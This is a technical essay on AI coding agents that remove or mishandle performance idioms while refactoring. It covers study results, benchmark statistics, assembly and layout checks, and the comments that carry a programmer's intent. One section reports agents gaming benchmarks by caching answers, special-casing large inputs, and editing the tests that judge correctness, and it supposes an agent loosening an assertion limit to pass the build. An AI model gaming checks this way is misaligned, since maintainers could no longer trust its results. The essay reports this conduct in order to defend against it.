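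Whether a change made the code faster often depended on the size of the input. In the library java-util, an agent replaced a scan through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with four keys and 4.8 times as fast with 600. It also failed to find a key if the program had added the keys in descending order.

Fourteen of the 30 accepted fixes changed the program's behaviour in a way the description didn't mention. One fix to the numerical library numbagg began calculating covariance (how much two quantities vary together) in a single pass through the data. Single-pass formulas typically subtract two large, nearly equal numbers, so a tiny rounding error can become a large part of the answer. In numbagg, the error reached 13% when the values were far from zero. The slower method, which goes through the data more than once,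 looks wasteful to a reader who doesn't know about the rounding.

The tests that came with the fixes were little help. Agents included a performance test or benchmark in 11% of all fixes. Among the accepted fixes, the agent's tests could run in 28 cases. In 17 of those, they also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix did anything. Another Rsbuild pull request included a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a call that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix. That test would still pass if someone later undid the optimisation or made the function 2,000 times slower.

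### What maintainers accept

Without measurements, acceptance of a pull request doesn't show that an optimisation works. In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,221 agent pull requests about performance into 52 topics. Projects rejected 36.5% of them, compared with 22.7% of agents' other requests. But projects accepted low-level optimisations far more often than changes to user interfaces, AI features or performance monitoring, and merged them fastest.

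This is weak evidence that agents are good at low-level code. The category covers work such as improvements to compilers and transpilers (programs that translate one programming language into another), which may contain few of the idioms discussed here. OpenAI's Codex also wrote more than 90% of the requests in it. People who use Codex usually submit its work from their own accounts, and Qi and colleagues found that the submitter also merged the request in 81% of the accepted cases. High acceptance may therefore mostly reflect developers approving work they had asked for.

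Such approval can be very quick. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a Codex fix four minutes after submitting it. The fix was supposed to store the frequencies in a sound so that zooming in would not recalculate them. But the new code never recorded which sound the stored frequencies belonged to, so its check for a match always failed and it recalculated them every time. In the pilot by Peng and colleagues, half of the accepted agent pull requests were merged within about two minutes, which leaves no time to repeat a serious benchmark. In the extension, the median time to merge was about five hours.

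Low-level work also loses its advantage when researchers divide the requests by type of project. Qi and colleagues found that compilers and other language projects accepted 51% of agents' performance fixes, slightly below the overall rate of 57%. For Codex's performance fixes, the rate was 56%, well below its overall 73%. One project supplied more than half of the fixes in that group, so neither the 51% nor the 56% is very dependable.

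The share of earlier agent pull requests a project had accepted predicted whether it would accept a performance fix much better than anything about the fix did. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had accepted more than 90% accepted 84%. Including a performance test made no detectable difference to whether a fix was accepted. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the pull requests they rejected.

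### What "clean this up" leaves to the agent

A request to clean up code, unlike a request for a speedup, doesn't tell the agent what to achieve, so the agent has to decide what is wrong with the code. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *CODETASTE*, using 100 large refactorings that human developers had made in open-source projects. The average refactoring changed about 2,600 lines in 92 files.

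They gave agents the code from before each refactoring, with either a detailed description of the change or just a few words about the area to improve. About 81 automatic rules per task then checked the result. Some looked for patterns that the human developer had introduced, and most looked for patterns that the developer had removed. An agent's score was the share of rules it satisfied, or zero if the project's tests got worse. GPT-5.2 scored highest:

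| Instruction | Average score, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Detailed description, about 1,900 characters | 69.6% |
| Area to improve, about 38 characters | 7.9% |
| Area to improve, with the agent writing a plan first | 15.1% |
| Area to improve, with several plans and a judge who knew the human's solution choosing the closest | 20.6% |

The four other models scored between 10.7% and 34.4% with the detailed description. All five models are older than today's best, which would probably score higher.

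Some of the work outside the 7.9% may still have been good, because there are many reasonable ways to improve a program and the rules count only the one that the human chose. But there were also clear failures. Some agents focused on something conspicuous, such as a typo in a class name, and ignored the larger problem. Others worked on the wrong part of the program or left it half converted.

The result means that an agent asked to "clean this up" will probably change something other than what the developer had in mind. A developer who knows why a strange-looking loop is fast would never put it on a list of things to fix. Without a list, the agent has to decide what to fix from the code, where a performance idiom stands out just as a typo does. Thillen and colleagues did not look at performance idioms or measure speed, so how often agents choose these idioms to fix is still unknown.

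Their results suggest that cleanup puts more code at risk when agents plan first. Agents given only an area to improve tended to make small changes, which limits the damage they can do. When they planned first, three of the models changed two to three times as many lines. The share of results that passed the tests also fell for some models, by up to 23 percentage points, but not for GPT-5.2.

The method of editing also affects the results. Even with detailed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project, and it passed the tests on 43% of tasks, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2, which edited each place individually. Blanket replacement is particularly bad for performance idioms because the same text can be redundant in one place and necessary in another, as with the kernel's read barriers after two similar waits.

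### Timing code before and after a refactoring

Almost no one seems to have published an experiment that times a program before and after a model makes it more readable. The closest is *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Intelligent Refactoring of Haskell Code* (2025), in which cooperating model-based agents refactored programs in Haskell, a functional language. The number of separate paths through the code fell by an average of 8.90%. Running time improved by 5.28% and memory allocation by 21.27%.

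So a model can tidy code without slowing it down. But, as with Bun's benchmarks, an overall gain can hide a serious slowdown in one function. These programs also probably contained few low-level idioms for a model to remove, because Haskell programmers seldom write padding, barriers or branchless masks by hand.

Much larger experiments exist, but their main results concern structure and correctness. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote Java code to make it more readable. It made the biggest changes in the first round, and each round reduced correctness by less than 1%. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent refactored 24,620 files of C++, Java and Python twice, once using only its own judgement and once with feedback from a code-quality tool. An experiment like this could fairly easily measure speed too, for files that can run by themselves.

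There is better evidence on what refactoring does when no agent is involved. Wang, Li and Tan (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*, measured the energy that Java programs used before and after 68 kinds of refactoring. One of them replaces a loop with a chain of operations, which many Java programmers find easier to read:

```java
for (Person p : people)                                    /* before */
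    if ("programmer".equals(p.getJob()))
        names.add(p.getName());

names = people.stream()                                    /* after  */
    .filter(p -> "programmer".equals(p.getJob()))
    .map(p -> p.getName())
    .collect(Collectors.toList());
```

Both versions produce the same list. The second used 13% more energy overall, and 12% to 27% more depending on the list's length.

Energy use rose or fell significantly in 51.8% of the comparisons across all the refactorings and input sizes. For 45.3% of the refactorings, whether energy use rose, fell or stayed the same depended on the size of the input. In real projects, only 36 of 481 refactoring commits from GitHub (7.5%) changed energy use significantly, though two-thirds of those changed it by at least 10%. Energy is an imperfect stand-in for speed, since the two were closely related in the small examples but only weakly in the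 real commits. Traini and colleagues, whose 2022 study Qi and colleagues cite, measured running time and found a significant change in 55% of refactoring commits.

Idiomatic code can also be faster. In a small test in *Making Python Code Idiomatic by Automatic Refactoring Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2022), snippets written in the usual Python style ran 1.09 to 2.07 times as fast as non-idiomatic equivalents. The paper describes this evidence as anecdotal, but it is plausible because many Python idioms use the interpreter's fast built-in routines, whereas performance idioms in C often do by hand what the compiler would not.

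Refactoring can raise or lower energy use, and Wang and colleagues found that language models could not reliably tell from the code which refactorings increased it. Agents have similar trouble even when speed is the goal. In *FrontierRefactor*, besides the submissions that ran slower, another 21.9% behaved correctly but changed the running time too little to distinguish from noise. The agents often favoured readable code over code that ran faster when measured. When they received timing results and could try again, their success rate rose from 16% to 40%.

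### Counting accidental slowdowns

None of this shows how often agents accidentally remove performance idioms while tidying. The pull-request studies cannot measure that rate because they select requests whose title or description presents the change as a performance improvement. An agent that unknowingly slows a program down will describe its change as a cleanup, so the request never enters the sample. All of the studies would have excluded the `event_hash` patch, whose message mentioned only simplicity and maintenance. Qi and colleagues discarded 270 candidates because they were new features or refactorings that merely mentioned performance.

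The failure rates from these studies don't show how often tidying slows code down either. An agent looking for a speedup works on code that takes a lot of time to run and often replaces the whole algorithm. An agent that is tidying mostly renames things, usually in code where speed hardly matters, but it has no reason to check the speed afterwards. Its rate of harm could be higher or lower than the rates in these studies.

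Timing a random sample of cleanups would be an inefficient way to find out. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of agents' cleanups touch a performance idiom, that the agent removes half of the idioms it touches, and that one removal in five does harm. There would then be three harmful removals in every 1,000 cleanups, so researchers would have to time more than 30,000 cleanups to find 100 harmful removals.

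Estimating the three numbers separately would take less work. Researchers could find out how often cleanups touch an idiom by reading existing commits in C, C++ and Rust, much as Horikawa and colleagues did for Java. Many of these edits are likely to end up in finished software, since projects merged 86.9% of the agents' pull requests in that study.

The other two numbers need a controlled trial. The researchers would collect several hundred functions whose project history explains the odd code and includes a measurement of its benefit. They would add some functions whose idioms no longer help, so that an agent couldn't get a perfect score by changing nothing. Each agent would then work on every function in its original project, starting afresh each time, with one of three requests:

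- clean up this file
- carry out a specific refactoring in the same function
- fix a small bug nearby

None of the requests would mention speed. Comparing their results would show how much of the risk comes from the open-ended wording and how much from letting an agent edit the file at all.

For each edit, the researchers would record whether the idiom survived, whether the output changed, and how the running time changed at several input sizes. They could skip the timing when the compiler produced identical machine code. Memory barriers and constant-time code would instead need tools that detect reordering or leaks.

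The trial would have to be fairly large. If 1% of edits did harm, the researchers would need 299 edits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful edit. They would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose 10 edits out of 1,000 really slow the program down, and the timing test catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest. It would flag about 35 edits, most of them wrongly. Timing those 35 again from scratch would leave about 11, nearly all of them real slowdowns.

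Timing 1,000 edits is feasible. The simpler of Qi and colleagues' two procedures took at most 30 minutes per fix, so 1,000 edits would take at most 500 hours of computer time, which researchers could spread over many machines.

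## Protecting the code with benchmarks and automatic checks

A project can protect its performance idioms without knowing how often agents remove them. It needs checks that fail when an idiom stops doing its job, and the right check depends on what that job is:

| What an edit could lose | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of a function | microbenchmark | slowdowns smaller than the noise |
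| A small amount of speed | instruction count | mispredicted branches, contention between cores |
| A conditional move or vector instruction | test on the generated assembly | other compilers and build settings |
| The size of a structure or position of a field | compile-time assertion | whether the layout is still the fastest |
| Deliberate wraparound | differential test at integer limits | combinations of inputs that the test leaves out |
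| A memory barrier | repeated ordering test on Arm | very rare reorderings |

Microbenchmarks and instruction counts measure speed. The other checks give a yes-or-no answer, and most take seconds, so a project can run them on every change.

### Tests on the generated assembly

An assembly test compiles a small function and searches the resulting instructions for a pattern. The developers of the programming language Go (2018) keep a directory of these tests for their compiler. This one, shortened and with different names and numbers, requires a conditional move:

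```go
func addThree(n int) int {
    sum := n + 3
    if sum < 0 {
        sum = 50
    }
    // amd64:"CMOVQLT"
    // arm64:"CSEL LT"
    return sum
}
```

The comments name the instruction that the compiler must emit on x86-64 (which Go calls amd64) and on 64-bit Arm. The source is an ordinary `if`, and the test fails only if the compiler emits something else for it, such as a jump. A project that protected a hot path this way could let an agent write the conditional in any form, as long as the compiler still emitted a conditional move.

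A minus sign before the pattern means the instruction must not appear. On x86-64, Go's tests forbid a conditional move when the program uses the chosen number to read from an array, but require one when it uses the number to write. This is probably because a read would have to wait for the conditional move, and later calculations would have to wait for the read, whereas little usually waits for a write.

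Other tests in the directory cover bit operations and vector code. One checks the compiled code of a function that counts the zeros at the low end of an eight-bit integer. The code must include an instruction that sets the bit just above those eight, so that an input of zero gives the correct answer, 8, without a separate branch. Another test checks that the compiler copies four 64-bit integers with two 16-byte vector reads and two 16-byte vector writes.

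A badly written assembly test can pass no matter what the compiler produces. Go matches each pattern from the start of the instruction, so a test that forbids `memmove` never fails, because the line it should catch begins with `CALL`. The Go developers recommend running a new test on an older compiler first to confirm that it fails there. Any check in the table can be tested in a similar way, by deliberately removing the idiom and confirming that the check detects the change. Many agents seem not to confirm that their tests can fail, since most of the agents' tests that Qi and colleagues could run also passed on the old code.

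By default, Go's test suite runs only the assembly tests for the machine's own processor type, so a developer on an Intel laptop could miss a regression on Arm. Tests like these can also fail because of an improvement, as LLVM's did when agents replaced an unnecessary bit count with zero.

### Assertions about memory layout

In 2023 kernel developers rearranged several large structures in Linux's networking code. Until then, programmers had ordered the fields partly by when they added them and partly by topic, according to Miller, in *Merge branch 'net-cacheline-optimizations'*. In the structure that describes a network device, the fields that the kernel uses for ordinary traffic were spread over 12 cache lines. Li (2023), in *net-device*, grouped them so that they took up four, and added checks such as these:

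```c
CACHELINE_ASSERT_GROUP_MEMBER(struct net_device, net_device_read_tx, mtu);
CACHELINE_ASSERT_GROUP_SIZE(struct net_device, net_device_read_tx, 152);
```

The build fails if `mtu` is outside the group of fields used for sending, or if that group exceeds 152 bytes. An agent that changed the fields back to being grouped by topic would get a compiler error. Anyone who gets the error can look up the reason in *net_device struct fast path usage breakdown* (2023), a kernel document that lists how the fast path uses each field.

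Kicinski (2023), a maintainer of the networking code, questioned in *cache* whether the checks were worthwhile. He asked whether programmers ever really moved fields out of a group, and guessed that they more often added fields carelessly. He suggested checking each group's size, which takes less typing and which he expected to catch both mistakes. The final patch needs both kinds of check, and contains both, because the size check as Li defined it fails only when a group is too large. It can't catch a field being moved out, which makes the group smaller.

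Neither check covers the order of fields within a group or whether the group starts on a cache-line boundary. Field sizes also vary with the processor and build options, so a limit that works for one build can make another fail even though nobody has changed the structure. One version of these checks did cause an automated test build to fail.

### Tests at integer limits and tests of memory ordering

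A widely read answer on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, *why is processing a sorted array faster than processing an unsorted array*, replaces a branch with a bit hack:

```c
if (data[c] >= 128) sum += data[c];                     /* branch */
int t = (data[c] - 128) >> 31;  sum += ~t & data[c];    /* mask   */
```

The answer warns that the two versions are not strictly equivalent, although they agree for every value in its array. They disagree when the subtraction overflows, which happens for the 128 smallest values of a 32-bit `int`. For example, subtracting 128 from the smallest value, −2,147,483,648, normally wraps around to 2,147,483,520. Because this result is positive, the mask version adds the original number, which the `if` version leaves out.

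A differential test that picks random 32-bit integers has about a one in 34 million chance of hitting such a value on each try. A test that always includes the smallest integer finds the difference immediately, which is why Hassnain's scripts used the ends of each range. In this example the `if` is the safer version, because signed overflow is undefined in C. A failed differential test shows that an edit changed the behaviour, but someone still has to decide which behaviour the program needs.

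For memory barriers, the equivalent is a litmus test run millions of times on an Arm machine, like the one that exposed Mohan's broken barrier. A failure proves that something is wrong, but a barrier may still be necessary even if the test passes without it.

### Making a benchmark measure the right thing

The data in a benchmark can hide the whole value of an idiom. The Stack Overflow answer timed both versions of its loop on one processor, a Core i7 920, with one compiler:

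| Data | Branch | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 11.777 s | 2.564 s |
| Sorted | 2.352 s | 2.587 s |

If an agent replaces the mask with the `if` and tests it on sorted data, the new code appears to take 9% less time, but on random data it takes 4.6 times as long. Test data is often sorted by accident, for instance when a programmer fills an array with a loop counter.

Random data can mislead too if there isn't enough of it. Algorithmica's *The Cost of Branching* describes a similar loop, which took about 14 clock cycles per number on a million random numbers and just over four once they were sorted. With only 1,000 unsorted numbers, which the processor could memorise over repeated runs, the loop also took about four. A benchmark for branchless code needs a lot of data, in the order the program will really receive it.

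The compiler may also remove the work that the benchmark is supposed to time:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += count_bits(data[i]);   /* may compile to nothing */

for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += count_bits(data[i]);
sink = total;                                           /* sink is volatile       */
```

If nothing uses `total`, the compiler can delete the loop, which makes the function look impossibly fast. Storing the final total in a volatile variable after the loop prevents this. Algorithmica instead made the running total itself volatile, to stop the compiler from using vector instructions. That isolates how much time the branch adds, but a project that copied the method would be timing different machine code from the code it ships.

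A compiler can also exploit the repetition in a benchmark. A copy of the Stack Overflow answer *Why is it faster to process a sorted array* (2018) describes how three compilers handled the branch. GCC used a conditional move, so the order of the data made no difference. Microsoft's compiler kept the branch. The benchmark added up the same array many times, and Intel's compiler rearranged the loops so that the program checked each number once and then added it repeatedly. This made the benchmark very fast but would not speed up a program that adds up each array once. A project that supports several compilers therefore has to run the benchmark with each of them.

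Padding and other protections against false sharing improve performance only when several cores are busy. Most of the gain from Torvalds's page-cache patches likewise appeared only with several threads. The kernel developers tested the new network structures with one thread per processor and different numbers of connections, measuring processor time per exchange of messages (*Analyze and Reorganize core Networking Structs to optimize cacheline consumption*, 2023). Results from a processor with a huge cache may not apply to one with a small cache. Li also planned to repeat the tests on an Arm machine with a 1.375 MB last-level cache, compared with 256 MB on the AMD machine.

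### How many runs a benchmark needs

Two runs of the same program seldom take exactly the same time. Suppose the times vary with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, and a project wants to detect a 3% slowdown. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real slowdown (the power). The usual formula gives the number of runs for each version:

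```text
runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 / 3)²  ≈  44
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because the timings of both versions vary. With 44 runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.07 percentage points. The test raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.1%. A true 3% slowdown produces a measured difference above 2.1% about 80% of the time.

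The number of runs depends on the square of the ratio between noise and slowdown, so halving the noise cuts it to a quarter:

| Run-to-run variation | Runs to detect 1% | Runs to detect 3% | Runs to detect 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63 | 7 | 3 |
| 5% | 393 | 44 | 16 |
| 10% | 1,570 | 175 | 63 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low, because the formula assumes that the project already knows how much its times vary.

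Many projects do far fewer benchmark runs. When Go's developers added conditional moves for x86-64, they compared the old and new compilers with five runs each, according to the commit message. One number-formatting benchmark became 31% faster, dropping from 181 to 125 nanoseconds, and five runs were plenty to show it. Another benchmark went from 4.99 to 4.66 seconds, an apparent gain of 6.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If run times vary by 5%, five runs of each version would detect a 3% slowdown only about one time in seven.

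A test that weak nearly always passes, so a pass doesn't show that the code is healthy. Hall's *How we know a router performance result is real* makes this point about the software company Apollo's router, a program that passes data requests to other services. Apollo guards against the problem with three performance gates, rules that a result must satisfy before anyone acts on it. The company discards a run if the test itself was broken or overloaded, ignores a measurement if repeated runs disagree too much, and only then compares the new version with the old one.

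Apollo repeats each run only five times, so it has to keep the noise low. It generates requests from a separate machine and creates the random test data from a fixed seed, so the data is the same every time. The seed alone cut the variation in response times from 244% to about 11%. Apollo also compares the response times of all requests rather than a single figure, such as the time within which 99% of them finish. This lets it detect changes of 2% to 3%, compared with about 6.5% when using the single figure. In one comparison, the faster half of the requests slowed down but the 99% figure stayed the same.

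That slowdown was within Apollo's 10% limit, so the company didn't count it as a regression. Such a limit keeps developers from chasing trivial changes, but ten successive slowdowns of 3%, each within the limit, make a program 34% slower. Comparing each release with one from a year earlier, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the total slowdown.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

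Running benchmarks on a simulated processor avoids most of the noise, because the results are almost the same every time. Oxc, a collection of JavaScript tools written in Rust, uses this method. In 2026 one of its developers simplified the code that reorders the fields of its data structures, which could easily have changed the memory layout. CodSpeed's report, *refactor(ast_tools): simplify struct field reordering*, lists 53 benchmarks as unchanged and three as skipped, with an overall difference of 0.02%. One benchmark moved by 3% and still counted as unchanged, so the threshold for reporting a change matters even with a simulated processor.

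Instruction counts are good for detecting edits that add work to a loop, but poor for detecting edits that make the same work take longer. *Decision Making Considered Harmful* (2020) describes a binary search that used 66 billion clock cycles when the search keys came in random order and 24 billion when they were sorted. Sorting the keys doesn't change which comparisons each search makes, so the number of instructions should stay nearly the same. The sorted searches were faster because the processor predicted the results of the comparisons much better. A project that relied on instruction counts alone would miss most of this difference, as well as slowdowns from false sharing.

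### False alarms and running costs

If Oxc timed its 53 benchmarks on a real processor and flagged every difference significant at the 5% level, a change that didn't affect performance would still cause 2.65 false alarms on average. If the benchmarks were independent, 93% of such changes would cause at least one false alarm, and developers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

One remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of benchmarks, which gives about 0.1% for each. The chance of any false alarm then falls to about 5%, but the number of runs needed to detect a 3% slowdown rises from 44 to about 96. With only five runs of each version, the rank-based test in Go's comparison tool can't detect a slowdown of any size at this level, because it can't give a probability below 0.8% even if every run of the new version is slower than every run of the old one.

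Another remedy is to retest only the flagged benchmarks, using new measurements. Of the 2.65 false alarms per change, about 0.13 would remain, or roughly one for every eight changes. Retesting also takes less time than using the stricter level, which matters because benchmarks are slow. If one run takes ten seconds, 44 runs of both versions for all 53 benchmarks take 13 hours.

Few projects can spend 13 hours on every pull request. They can instead run the assertions, assembly tests and instruction counts on every change, time only the benchmarks that use the edited functions, and run the full set nightly. A slowdown may then go unnoticed until the next morning, but a day's changes are few enough to search through.

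### Agents that use profiles and tests

Agents make better use of measurements that are collected automatically. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a profile of where a program spends its time, then rebuilds, tests and profiles the program after each attempt. The agent has up to five attempts, and the system keeps the fastest version that passes the tests. The profiler samples the running program 100 times a second, and a language model writes a short summary of the results.

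They tested it with GPT-5.1 on two sets of optimisation tasks, mostly from Python projects with parts in C or other low-level languages. To succeed, the agent had to produce correct code with at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, without cheating. The success rate rose from 19.6% for a standard agent to 39.2% on the 102 tasks of GSO, and from 26% to 74% on the 100 tasks of SWE-fficiency-Lite. Running the standard agent five times and picking the best result in hindsight reached only 26.5% and 68%, at two to four times the cost.

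The researchers also left out parts of the feedback. These are the results on GSO:

| Feedback after each attempt | Code was correct | Matched the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 91.2% | 29.4% |
| Timing and tests | 96.1% | 20.6% |
| Timing and profile | 95.1% | 34.4% |
| Timing, tests and profile | 96.1% | 39.2% |

Tests alone made the code correct more often but no faster. The profile helped the agent find the right place to work. In the numerical library NumPy, for example, it showed that a text-replacement function spent most of its time creating small objects in C code, which Python's standard profiler can't detect. The agent's first two attempts made the function 1.4 and 2.4 times as fast as the original. After further profiles, it wrote a dedicated C routine that made the function 5.9 times as fast. When the researchers only told an agent how to use a profiler and let it decide when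 to use it, the agent matched the expert on 16.7% of the tasks.

The same feedback would also suit an agent that was tidying code, though none of these agents was. Before an edit, a profile would show the agent that an odd-looking function accounts for a third of the running time. Timing the code afterward would show whether the cleanup had slowed it down.

The system's method of choosing tests would need to change first. To save time, it runs only the tests affected by an edit, which cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on GSO. It finds them by recording which lines of Python each test uses, so it can overlook changes to C or Rust. For the tokenizers library, whose core is in Rust, it selected an average of one test out of 125. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such code can go undetected between attempts, and performance idioms are most common there.

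*How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes how OpenAI uses agents to find slowdowns after they have reached users. When a performance alert fires, an agent investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. After the fix goes live, another agent checks whether performance has returned to normal. In just over three months in 2026, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600. OpenAI built the system because agents were producing changes faster than engineers could check their effect on speed. Spier describes the same problem in *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*.

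Finding a root cause in about a third of the cases is useful, since each one saves an engineer from searching through metrics and recent changes. The total doesn't show how many of the other investigations began with false alarms, or how many of the proposed fixes worked. The system also depends on an alert, and if an agent removes a bit hack and makes one function 3% slower, the effect on a large web service may be too small to trigger one.

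### Agents that cheat on the benchmark

An agent can improve a benchmark's result without improving the program. In an early version of Deng and colleagues' experiment, an agent that received only timings produced 18 fast patches on SWE-fficiency-Lite that were cheats. Fourteen stored results or other data between runs. The benchmark repeated the same operation many times and averaged the timings, so the agent calculated the answer once and then returned the stored copy. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number of cheats fell to three.

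Other cheats were harder to prevent. One task was to speed up the printing of large arrays in xarray, a library for labelled arrays. The agent's code formatted only the first and last rows when an array was very large. The benchmark used arrays that large, but the library's own tests didn't, so the tests passed. In another task, the agent's patch changed test files that the benchmark used to judge correctness.

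These agents had instructions to make code faster, which gave them a reason to cheat that a tidying agent doesn't have. But a tidying agent still has to get the build to pass, and if a layout assertion fails, the easiest fix is to change the 152 to 160. Projects can require a person to approve any change to a benchmark, an assertion or an expected instruction. They can also hide some performance tests from the agent, as GSO does, and vary the inputs so that stored answers are useless.

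### Review by another model

All these checks protect only what someone thought to check. An AI reviewer can look for problems that nobody anticipated, and it caught a possible one in the hash-table cleanup that Penev wrote with Codex in May 2026. The relevant lines, slightly shortened, were:

```c
static const struct hlist_head empty_buckets[1];                        /* before */
static const struct ftrace_hash empty_hash = { .buckets = empty_buckets };

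static const struct ftrace_hash empty_hash = {};                        /* after  */
```

`empty_hash` stands for a table with nothing in it, but its array still needs one empty bucket because the kernel calculates the number of buckets as `1 << size_bits`. For the empty table `size_bits` is zero, which gives one bucket. Code that loops over the table without first checking whether it is empty will therefore look in that bucket. In the old version the bucket existed and contained zero, so the loop ended safely, but in the new version the loop would read whatever came next in memory.

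Sashiko, the AI system that reviews kernel patches, explained this and named a function that might run such a loop. It warned that the kernel could crash if the memory there wasn't zero. Rostedt forwarded the warning within hours of the patch and commented that he would let the AIs argue it out.

The warning describes a possible crash, and nobody in the exchange reported a real one. But the reasoning is specific enough to check, and depends on a calculation in a different part of the code from the lines Codex simplified. An ordinary test could easily miss the fault, because the neighbouring memory may well contain zero.

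An AI reviewer's opinion about speed deserves less trust than a measurement. Zheng and colleagues tested a panel of model reviewers, which rejected two good patches over slowdowns that nobody had measured. When an AI reviewer warns of a slowdown, a project can run the relevant benchmark and use the timing to decide whether to reject the patch.

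## Protecting the code with comments, names and instructions

When an assertion about memory layout fails, the build stops, but the error doesn't include the reason the size matters, and an agent may simply raise the limit. A comment can give that reason, and it also helps an agent that reads the code before any check fails.

### A weak comment and a strong one

Here is the branchless sum from the Stack Overflow benchmark, written as a function with a weak comment:

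```c
/* Optimised. Do not change! */
long long sum_large(const int *v, size_t n)
{
    long long sum = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int below = (v[i] - 128) >> 31;
        sum += ~below & v[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

A strong comment gives the reason for the odd form, the simpler version that someone tried, the measurement with its hardware and compiler, and the check that fails if the code gets worse. In this one the timings are real and the benchmark command is invented:

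```c
/*
 * Adds the values that are at least 128. Uses a mask because the
 * values arrive in random order, so the processor mispredicts an if.
 * Tried: if (v[i] >= 128) sum += v[i];
 *   random order:  if 11.8 s,  mask 2.6 s
 *   sorted:        if  2.4 s,  mask 2.6 s
 *   (Core i7 920, Visual Studio 2010, x64 release build, 2012)
 * Values must be 0 to 255. The mask is wrong near INT_MIN.
 * Check: "make bench-sum" fails if random order takes 20% longer.
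 */
```

An agent can work out much more from the second comment:

| Situation | With the weak comment | With the strong comment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants to replace the mask with an `if` | forbidden, with no reason | slower on random data, so keep the mask |
| The program now sorts the values first | still forbidden | the `if` may be slightly faster, so time both |
| The project moves to a new compiler | still forbidden | the old timings may not hold, so run the benchmark |
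| The agent wants to rename `below` | forbidden | harmless |
| A programmer wants to use the function for any `int` | no warning | wrong result near `INT_MIN` |

The weak comment gives an agent no way to check whether the mask is still needed, so an agent that obeys it will keep the mask forever. The strong comment also shows how old its evidence is. The processor dates from 2008, and today's compilers can often turn the `if` into branchless instructions, so an agent should rerun the benchmark before relying on those timings. If the `if` version is now just as fast, the agent can replace the mask with it and delete the comment.

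A comment that only describes the calculation, such as "add the value if it is at least 128", may be worse than none, because an agent can use it as an exact specification for the simpler version. Agents are also likely to delete such a comment. SkillsMP's *Code Simplification*, a prompt developers can install for their agents, tells them to delete comments that explain what code does and keep those that explain why.

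An eight-line comment on a two-line calculation is reasonable in a hot path but excessive almost anywhere else. The full measurements can go in the commit message, but the reason for writing the code this way should stay in the file, because an agent may never look at the history.

### Comment rules in Linux and Rust

The *Linux Kernel patch submission checklist* requires every memory barrier to have a comment that "explains the logic of what they are doing and why." The kernel's patch-checking script, checkpatch, enforces part of this rule by printing `memory barrier without comment` when it finds a barrier with no comment nearby.

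Until 2013 the script printed this warning only in strict mode. Perches made it a normal warning in *checkpatch*, and conceded that the script "only looks for existence of any comment, not at the comment content." A comment containing only the word "barrier" would pass. Peter Zijlstra, the kernel developer who had asked for the change, proposed adding "please refer to the pairing barrier and describe the ordering requirements" to the warning, but the patch kept the short text. Zijlstra's version would have been more useful to an agent because it specifies what the comment must contain.

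The warning is easy to overlook. In one log from netdev, the kernel's networking project, it appears after six messages about long lines. It also does not protect against deletion, because if an agent removes a barrier along with its comment, the script has nothing to flag.

Rust programmers put a comment beginning `// SAFETY:` before an `unsafe` block to explain why the operation is valid, and Rust's standard code checker, Clippy, can warn when it is missing. Feng (2025), in *rust*, added memory barriers to the kernel's Rust code with comments like these:

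```rust
// SAFETY: An empty asm block.
unsafe { core::arch::asm!("") };

// SAFETY: `smp_mb()` is safe to call.
unsafe { bindings::smp_mb() };
```

The first block contains no instructions, so it looks like dead code. Another comment above it explains that Rust assumes inline assembly may access any memory, so the compiler can't move memory accesses across it. The second comment only asserts that the call is safe.

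Even a good safety comment may not stop an agent from deleting or replacing the code, because it explains why an operation is allowed, not why it is necessary. For example, Rust has a standard function for the same job as the empty assembly, `compiler_fence`, which most readers would find clearer. Feng explains in the commit message that `compiler_fence` doesn't suit the kernel, whose memory model differs from Rust's. The comments in the file don't mention this, so an agent that reads only the file could easily replace the assembly with `compiler_fence`.

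Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation says that a comment should explain each use of `data_race()`, which marks a memory access that may conflict with another thread's, by recording why the programmer considers the conflict harmless. A project could have its own label for comments about speed, such as `PERF:`, and a script that requires the name of an existing benchmark after each label.

### Names and types that carry the intent

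An agent may move a line to another function and leave its comment behind. But a function or macro name moves with the code, so `a.wrapping_add(b)` still shows that the wraparound is deliberate wherever the agent puts it. The same is true of `READ_ONCE`, which prevents what the Linux kernel's *memory barriers.txt* calls "all sorts of 'creative' transformations" by the compiler.

A type can protect many lines at once:

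```rust
h = h.wrapping_mul(31).wrapping_add(b);    /* intent in each call */
h = h * Wrapping(31) + Wrapping(b);        /* intent in the type  */
```

In the second version, `h` has the type `Wrapping<u32>`, for which the ordinary `*` and `+` always wrap. An agent that prefers plain operators can use them without breaking the hash. If it changes the type of `h` to `u32`, the build fails at this line, whereas the first version still compiles without errors or warnings if the agent replaces the method calls with plain operators.

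Padding benefits in the same way:

```text
struct pool { long limit; char unused[56]; long used; };     C
struct Pool { limit: u64, used: CachePadded<AtomicU64> }     Rust
```

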